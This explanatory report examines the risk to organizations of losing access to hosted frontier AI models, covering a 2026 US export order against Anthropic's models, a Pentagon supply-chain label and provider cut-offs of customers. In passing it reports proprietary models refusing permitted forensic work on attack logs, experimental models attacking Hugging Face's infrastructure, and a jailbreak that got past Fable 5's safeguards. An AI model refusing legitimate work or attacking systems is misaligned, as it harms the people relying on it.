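# Whether organizations should avoid depending on frontier AI models whose access can be revoked

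## What can be revoked, and the choice organizations face

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Most organizations that use one access it over the internet, on machines they neither own nor control. The company that runs those machines can stop serving a customer, and a government with authority over that company can order it to stop. An organization that relies on such a model has to decide whether to accept the risk of losing access, hedge against it, or avoid it by running a model itself.

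### The chain behind one request

A bank might use a frontier model to review loan agreements. An employee uploads a contract, and the bank's software splits it into passages, adds an instruction such as "list every clause that departs from our standard terms", and sends everything to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The model returns an answer within seconds, and a reviewer checks it before the bank signs.

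That answer depends on four parties. The bank runs the software that sends the request, along with instructions, code for reading the answers and tests that its engineers tuned to one model. A cloud company resells access to the model under the bank's existing contract. The model provider trained the model, sets the terms of use and decides how long each version stays on sale. The fourth party is the provider's government, which has no contract with the bank and affects it only through its power over the provider. In June 2026, a US export order led the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Users in allied countries lost access with no warning and no remedy under contract, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*.

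A backup protects an organization only against losing the links in the chain that it replaces. If the bank buys the same model from a second cloud company, it is protected only against losing the first cloud company. A contract with a second American provider protects it if the first provider fails, but both providers are subject to the same government. A supplier in another country is subject to that country's government.

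The chain is often longer than four. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, an annual market study from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, reported that US companies bought ready-made products for 76% of their AI uses and built the rest. A bank that buys a finished contract-review product adds a software vendor to the chain, and may not know which provider's model reads its contracts.

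### Hosted, open-weight and self-run models

A model's weights are its learned numbers, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. A *hosted* model runs on machines that the provider or its cloud partner controls, and customers use it over the internet. An *open-weight* model has weights that anyone may download, under a licence that may set conditions. A *self-run* model is one that an organization runs from its own copy of the weights, on hardware it owns or rents.

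"Open-weight" describes who may have the weights, and "self-run" describes who operates the model, so an open-weight model can still be hosted by someone else. Suppose the bank uses Kimi, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Moonshot, through a cloud company's API. The cloud company can cut off the bank's access the same day, but the bank can then find another host for identical weights or run them itself. A customer who loses access to Anthropic's Claude has no such option, because Anthropic does not publish the weights.

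Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, as Hrant Kostanyan points out in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). A bank with a copy on its own disks is therefore better protected than one that plans to download the weights later. A bank that runs its copy on rented machines still depends on the provider.

Many organizations could not make these distinctions among their own models. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) surveyed people at organizations with 100 or more employees, along with consultants who serve them. About 27% of the enterprises that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

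### Revocation, outage and retirement

A hosted model can become unavailable for three reasons, and the bank's reviewers may see the same error message each time. An *outage* is an unintended loss of service that the provider is trying to repair. A *retirement* is the scheduled withdrawal of an old model version for all customers. A *revocation* is a decision by a provider or government to end or suspend a customer's access.

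| | Did someone decide on it? | Who can reverse it? | Does the customer know a date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | No | The provider or cloud company, which is already trying | No date for the repair |
| Retirement | Yes | The provider | Yes, the last day of service, in advance |
| Revocation | Yes | The provider or government that took the decision | Usually neither the start nor the end |

The middle test matters most for what the bank does next. In an outage, the party that can restore service wants to do so, so the bank can reasonably wait if the work isn't urgent. When a model is retired, waiting is no longer an option, but the bank has time to prepare because its engineers know the date by which their software must work with another model. When access is revoked, the bank gets no notice, and only the party that ended access can restore it. If a government ordered the revocation, the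 provider needs permission to restore access, even if it wants the customer back.

Some losses fall just outside these definitions. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and compromised its infrastructure. Kostanyan writes that Hugging Face's staff asked leading proprietary models to analyze the attack logs, but the models refused because their safeguards treated the forensic work as hacking. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Nobody had revoked Hugging Face's access to the proprietary models, but for that task the effect was much the same.

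### How few providers there are

Kostanyan also reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of production API use among US enterprises, which bears on how much of the economy depends on these chains. Kostanyan leads AI governance at Reflection, which sells open-weight models, and so has a commercial interest in the point. But the figure comes from Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures, which has the opposite interest because it invests in Anthropic, the company their study ranks first.

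Between 7 and 25 November 2025, the Menlo team surveyed 495 US decision-makers at companies already using AI. Respondents reported what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. The team weighted the answers by the size of each company's use and compared the totals with published financial figures. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a total of 88%. Tully and colleagues call this a share of "usage", but they explain in a note that the shares approximate dollars spent.

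That distinction has since become a large one. In Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published on 3 November, the same team put Anthropic at 55% of enterprise API spending, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%. Together that is 95%, so the 88% was already out of date as a measure of money. Open-weight models took 4% of the spending but 19% of the usage. Prices explain the gap. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, a Chinese newspaper's account of the same study, gives average prices of about $0.13 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. If open models handle 19% of the tokens at those prices, they collect

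$$\frac{0.19 \times 0.13}{0.19 \times 0.13 + 0.81 \times 0.70} \approx 4\%$$

of the money, which matches Menlo's figure. It also means that closed models of every make handle at most about 81% of the tokens. Anyone who wants to know how much *work* would stop if the leading closed models vanished should start from that lower number, with the caution that the dearer tokens probably go to the harder tasks.

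Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) gave the three firms 32%, 25% and 20% of usage, or 77% in all. The first increase in Menlo's series may partly reflect a switch from usage to a different measure. The 2026 survey was also smaller, with nearly 400 US decision-makers.

Other surveys disagree about who leads. a16z, also a venture capital firm, found in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* that OpenAI held about 56% of large companies' spending. VentureBeat found Google ahead in production use, at 68% of enterprises against 41% for OpenAI, but that count includes anyone using Google's cloud service. These rankings would matter little to the bank, because the same few companies appear in all of them.

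Payment records, which do not rely on anyone's memory, show that many firms already have an account with a second AI supplier. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, used the transactions of American businesses on Ramp, a corporate-spending platform. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which was growing fast. The first two shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. That is about half of those that paid for AI. Payment data cannot show whether these firms' workflows would run on the second supplier's models.

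Figures from the financial sector are more relevant to a bank, and they suggest that cloud supply is at least as concentrated as model supply. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three cloud providers made up 73% of all the cloud providers that firms reported, while the top three model providers made up 44% of the model providers. Large general-purpose models were only 17% of AI uses, so the 44% covers many older and more specialized systems. A later international survey, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. The three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of the firms.

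This dependence extends beyond minor tools. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its headline figure, which covers the systems that matter most to a firm, from the latest edition of the British survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarizes a further concern from European Central Bank researchers, that institutions relying on the same technology share its risks even when they use it for different tasks. If a bank loses its model, its competitors may lose theirs at the same time.

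### Three answers

Some say organizations should avoid depending on models that others can switch off. Kostanyan compares using closed models to renting and using open weights to owning, and argues that an owner can run the model on its own hardware, where no provider can change the terms.

Others would use the strongest hosted models and keep a second model or a manual process as a fallback for when the first is unavailable. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend something similar for countries rather than companies: negotiate guarantees of access, build the capacity to run models domestically, and keep open-weight models as a hedge.

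The third answer is to accept the risk. The reasoning is that cut-offs are rare, whereas an organization that avoids the risk has to put up with a weaker model, or the expense and staffing needed to run one, every day. Few people defend this in print, but Menlo's spending figures are consistent with many buyers having accepted the risk, deliberately or not. Paul Henninger, a consulting head at the accounting firm KPMG, told Daftari (2026), in *The push for AI sovereignty*, that there was no "wholesale shift away from commercial providers". His clients increasingly want more say over where their models and data are kept.

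The dispute is partly about what organizations gain by owning a model. Fazl Barez, who researches AI governance at Oxford, told Daftari that a company can run a model entirely on its own servers and still have little idea of what it might do. Nobody can remotely switch off a copy on the company's own machines, but Barez's point is a reason to doubt that running a model in-house settles the matter.

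### Why one organization may need several answers

The bank can decide separately for each workflow, because workflows differ in how long they can be down and how much worse they perform on a weaker model. Loan review can probably go without AI for a few days while lawyers read the contracts themselves. If a customer-service chatbot is down for an hour, a queue forms, but a cheaper model may handle most of its questions. Kharazian expects the same of customer-service work in general. In the Ramp data, that work made up 13.3% of the AI spending that could be assigned to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June, while engineering teams accounted for 72%. A software team that has given long tasks to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps by itself, may find that no other model can finish them, though the bank's customers would not notice for weeks.

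The potential loss varies just as much between organizations. Among businesses on Ramp, the median spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI, and the top 1% spent a median of $10,200. The median business could lose every model it uses with little effect.

A workflow that looks safe to leave without a fallback when the bank considers it alone may not be safe if the bank runs forty workflows on one provider's models. A revocation would stop all forty on the same day, and the lawyers who were going to read the loan contracts by hand may be the same people the compliance team was counting on.

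## How a government can cut off a model

A government can order a provider to stop supplying a frontier model, or it can forbid its own agencies and contractors to use it. In 2026 the United States did both to Anthropic. The order to the provider cut off every customer from two models within five hours, while the ban on use affected a much smaller group and allowed up to 180 days to comply.

### Nineteen days in June

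Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was generally available and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets trusted organizations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix security holes in software.

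Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and resells its models, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what happened next, based on interviews with people on the various sides. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

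The order came at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, the order required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. By 10pm both models were offline for everyone, including Americans.

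Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. If a Canadian uses Fable 5 in Chicago, US export rules can treat supplying controlled technology to that person as an export to Canada. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

By the terms of the order, Anthropic *over-complied*, meaning it cut off more customers than legally required, but Lutnick seems to have expected this. According to a post by a reporter on the story, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

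Customers who bought the models through a cloud company also lost access. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a copy of the notice on a site that tracks service failures, lists the event as a "minor" outage. Google's and Microsoft's clouds lost Fable 5 too, so a contract with a second cloud company did not protect customers.

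Anthropic's engineers met officials in Washington almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick, in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. Customers could not have known the answers, because Commerce had published nothing.

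Access came back in stages, starting with organizations the government had approved by name. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the entities listed in an annex to a new letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The list held more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers used. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records that an engineer found it working on AWS the same day. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for other Glasswing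 partners, including those abroad.

### What customers lost and what they got back

All of Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, including Opus 4.8, which many customers could use instead. Customers had also had access to Fable 5 for only three days, too short for most organizations to have built much that depended on it. The June case is therefore good evidence of how fast a government can remove a model, but not of how much damage a removal would do to workflows that had relied on a model for a year.

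Fable 5 also came back with a new *safety classifier*, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. In over 99% of cases it stops the technique that Amazon reported, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. A software team that had tested its tools on Fable 5 on 10 June would need to test them again in July, because an older model might now handle some of the tools' requests.

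Anthropic also promised the government that it would give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a shared voluntary standard for the industry. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick tied lifting the controls to commitments of this kind and said his department could reimpose restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet them. Customers' access therefore now depends partly on whether Anthropic keeps these promises.

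### What set it off

According to Anthropic, the jailbreak was trivial. On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. This turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also contained a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with access to those models and Amazon's report could check it.

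The government never published its reasons. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no details of the jailbreak. He wrote instead that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI official, publicly claimed that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model, as quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

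Distrust had been building for weeks. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Press accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

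A source close to Anthropic also told Herrera and Nolan that the company had already cut off a global telecommunications firm at the government's request. That revocation needed no formal order, and outsiders learned of it only because of the later dispute. The number of other such cases is unknown.

The two sides' accounts of the final hours are compatible, since a 90-minute ultimatum could explain both. Sacks says Anthropic refused to act, and a source familiar with Anthropic says the warning came without any earlier sign of concern. More important for customers, someone close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If that is true, the approval protected customers for three days.

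### How a letter became a shutdown

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US government the power to control exports of civilian technology with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this power through the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a *deemed export*, treated as an export to that person's home country.

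BIS normally controls a technology by describing it on a public list, so companies can check whether their products are covered. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have added the weights of some advanced models to that list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". As a result, providers and their customers had no general rule in June 2026 for identifying which models the government might restrict.

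Commerce used a faster tool called an *is-informed letter*, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter binds the company immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign person anywhere in the world.

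Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about that risk, but it finds no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreign person regardless of country.

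The order was also new in treating the use of a running service as an export. If an analyst at the bank's Toronto office sends Fable 5 a loan agreement, the weights stay on the machines that host the model, and the analyst receives only text. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS did not yet have that power.

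The government can argue that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, as Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers could count as controlled technology, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop them.

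In *distillation*, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities this way, granting access might also amount to releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises this possibility but gives a good reason to doubt it. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can, with much effort, work back from it to the source code. If that risk does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make model access one.

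Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Even if Legion was right about the law, the order had already taken effect, because Anthropic obeyed it within hours despite publicly disagreeing with it. Any provider facing criminal penalties would probably do the same, so a customer gains little from knowing that a cut-off might be unlawful.

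Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. A provider with such controls could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. American firms with American staff would then be safer than they were in June, but a bank in Frankfurt would be just as exposed.

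### Staged releases and the argument over licensing

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days of access, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to qualify, and developers and officials would jointly choose the partners with early access. The final text states that nothing in the part of the order on this framework authorizes mandatory licensing.

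On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked for this limit and that it had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

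The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, but it is not alone in this reading. When Trump signed the order, a commentator at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy group, predicted that it would amount to involuntary preapproval. In the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the commentator treated the events of June as confirmation. But a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not provide approvals for companies' AI releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models.

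The official is right in the sense that no statute requires a licence. But a company that delays a finished product because officials asked it to, and releases it once they agree, is behaving as though it needed one. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August without publishing it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still secret and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two are not independent assessments.

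For the bank, a staged release is a much smaller problem than a revocation. The 12-day delay to GPT-5.6 did not stop any loan reviews. Staged releases hurt organizations that had planned around a launch date or whose competitors got early access.

### Whether it will happen again

The June episode was arguably a one-off. The administration and Anthropic were already fighting over military use of Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. Shutdowns also have downsides for the United States. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releasing and exporting frontier models could help Chinese competitors, and similar concerns gave officials reason to end the episode quickly.

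This explanation doesn't account for GPT-5.6. The government asked OpenAI to hold back the new model even though the two had no comparable feud and Altman had sat beside Trump at a G7 meeting the week before. The request shows that officials are willing to intervene with companies other than the one they dislike. But because it only delayed a launch, and OpenAI agreed to it, it doesn't show that Commerce would shut down another company's model that was already in use.

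In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, and he made a similar reservation when he lifted the controls. Woodward and Rogoyski, who studied what the order means for other countries, conclude that the risk of losing access is now demonstrated rather than theoretical.

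Few people on either side want the government to give up this power. In an essay that month, before the order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) proposes a permanent security review agency with emergency powers and milder remedies than a worldwide shutdown. These proposals would give providers reasons, procedures and a chance to respond, but they would also make the government's power to withdraw a model on sale a normal part of law.

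One case cannot establish how often governments will cut off models, but it suggests that new models with strong hacking skills are the most exposed. The order cut off two models whose skills worried officials, three days after their release, and left older ones available. Pre-release testing may catch more problems before customers depend on a model, so that some releases are delayed instead of revoked. Until there is a longer record, an organization has good reason to keep its previous model working for some weeks after moving to a new one.

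### When a government bars its own suppliers

The second route is to remove the right to use a model that is still running. Anthropic's contracts for national security work barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and it refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) covers the dispute through the later court opinion.

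On 3 March he determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The legal basis was a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Herrera and Nolan report that the government had never applied the label to an American business before. The label barred the military and any contractor working on a Pentagon contract from using Anthropic's models.

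That last phrase greatly narrows what a contractor has to give up. If the bank handles payments for an air base, it may not use Claude on that contract, but it can still use Claude to review ordinary loans. Hegseth had announced a much broader rule, under which companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department at all. A contractor that acted on the announcement would have stopped using Claude for far more of its work than one that waited for the formal terms.

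The protections that would have helped in June also work differently under this ban. A second American provider is a complete substitute, because the ban names only Anthropic. Running a model in-house does not help, because the ban restricts use wherever the weights are stored. A government could use the same kind of rule to keep an open-weight model out of its suppliers' systems without needing access to any copy of it.

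Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March, and her order also blocked a broader government ban on its technology. In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to pause the Pentagon's declaration, although the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Lin's first ruling came 23 days after Hegseth's determination, which is fast for a court but still longer than the entire June shutdown, which lasted 19 days.

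The California court blocked the parallel designation in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, holding that the department had "ample support" for its view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. The 180 days had run out on 2 September, so a contractor that waited for the appeal ruling before replacing Claude would have missed the deadline.

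On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to take the case. Writing that day, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings favorable to the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). If the panel's ruling stands, a defense contractor's choice of AI model will depend on whether the department trusts the provider, and the contractor has no say in that relationship.

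## How a provider can cut off a customer

Providers also cut off customers without a government order. In the best-documented cases since mid-2025, the customer was a competitor of the provider, had been bought by one, had a majority owner in a country the provider would not serve, or used the service in a way its terms forbid.

| Customer and date | Provider's stated reason | Notice | Share of its use affected | What happened next |
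|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, an AI code editor, June 2025 | OpenAI was reportedly buying it, and computing capacity was short | Less than a week | Nearly all its direct supply of three Claude models | It bought capacity elsewhere and promoted a Google model |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | It broke Anthropic's terms on competing products | None reported | Claude, except for benchmarks and safety tests | It carried on with its own models |
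| Chinese-controlled companies, September 2025 | Their governments can compel them to share data | None, as the rule applied at once | All use of Anthropic's services | They needed other suppliers |
| A unit of Israel's defence ministry, September 2025 | Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians | No formal notice, but a public review began in August | Specified storage and AI subscriptions | It reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon |
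| Cursor, an AI code editor, August 2026 | OpenAI did not trust its new owner, SpaceX, to keep to the terms | 76 days | About 5% of user traffic, by Cursor's count | It never lost access, because OpenAI extended the deadline and then signed a new deal |

### When the customer is a competitor

Windsurf sells an editor that uses AI models from several providers to write and change software. In early June 2025, days after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew most of the Claude capacity it sold to the company. Windsurf protested in a post that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity. The post now appears as *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) under the name of Cognition, an AI company that later bought Windsurf.

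Windsurf found some replacement capacity at other companies that host Claude, but not enough to serve everyone at such short notice. So it removed the three Claude models for free users and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to encourage paying users to switch to it. Anyone could still use Claude in the editor by entering their own API key, which made them Anthropic's direct customers. The cut-off therefore harmed Windsurf more than it harmed its users.

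Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the decision to cut Windsurf's access to Claude by saying, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned limited computing capacity, and a provider that has to ration its service will start with customers it expects to lose. But the takeover probably mattered more, because OpenAI's deal collapsed in July and on 16 July Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than the ones they had lost.

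Anthropic then cut off OpenAI itself. Wired reported in early August 2025 that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude's coding tool, which Anthropic called a breach of its terms. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and noted that its own API remained open to Anthropic. The loss did OpenAI little harm because it had its own frontier models.

### When a competitor buys the customer

Cursor, another AI code editor, had used OpenAI's models for nearly four years when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company on 14 August 2026. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, so Cursor now belonged to one of OpenAI's competitors. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's contract on 12 November and would not supply its next model, Astra, in the meantime.

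OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that "we cannot be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms". Its examples were that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

OpenAI also had two commercial reasons to leave. In IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the analyst Arnal Dayaratna argued that the main worry was distillation. Cursor's users generate many answers to programming tasks with OpenAI's models, and these answers would be good training data for Grok. Nobody has accused Cursor of misusing them. Dayaratna also pointed out that the withdrawal would help Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, because a leading competitor would lose access to the same models.

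The cut-off would have been partial. OpenAI told users that they could keep using its models in the chat and agent features that Cursor runs on their own computers, by supplying an API key or connecting through a cloud company. This did not cover autocomplete, agents that run in the cloud, scheduled automations or Cursor's command-line tool. A company that used Cursor only for chat would have had to get a new key and pay a new bill, while one that had built automations on OpenAI's models would have had to move them to another model.

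The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended the 12 November deadline, and weeks later it had still announced no end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Constantin reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) that the editor, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the deal contains stronger protections on how customers may use its models and their output.

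Those protections suggest that distillation was a real concern for OpenAI, and a bigger one than keeping customers for Codex. If it had mainly wanted to weaken a rival editor, it would have had little reason to come back. The announcement may also have been a bargaining move, which would fit the outcome too. Either way, a software team that rebuilt its automations by 12 November did work that turned out to be unnecessary. A team that waited lost nothing, but it was lucky, because nobody outside the negotiations could have known that they would succeed.

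Cursor was better protected than Windsurf because it sold models from several providers, including its new owner's. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic, though many developers doubted that figure. Anthropic promised Cursor more Claude capacity, whereas in June 2025 it had cut Windsurf's supply over a takeover that never happened. Dayaratna suggests that Anthropic's use of SpaceX's computing power explains the difference. If so, a customer trying to predict a cut-off needs to know what its owner and the provider buy from each other, as well as whether they compete.

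### When the owner or the conduct is the problem

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not support, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group lost access along with its parent. The rule is easier to enforce than the June 2026 order, which depended on each user's nationality, because company records often show who owns a customer. A company can lose access without changing anything it does if a Chinese group buys a majority of its shares.

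Microsoft restricted a customer's access because of how the customer used its service. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review. In September, its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of AI services and storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work in Israel.

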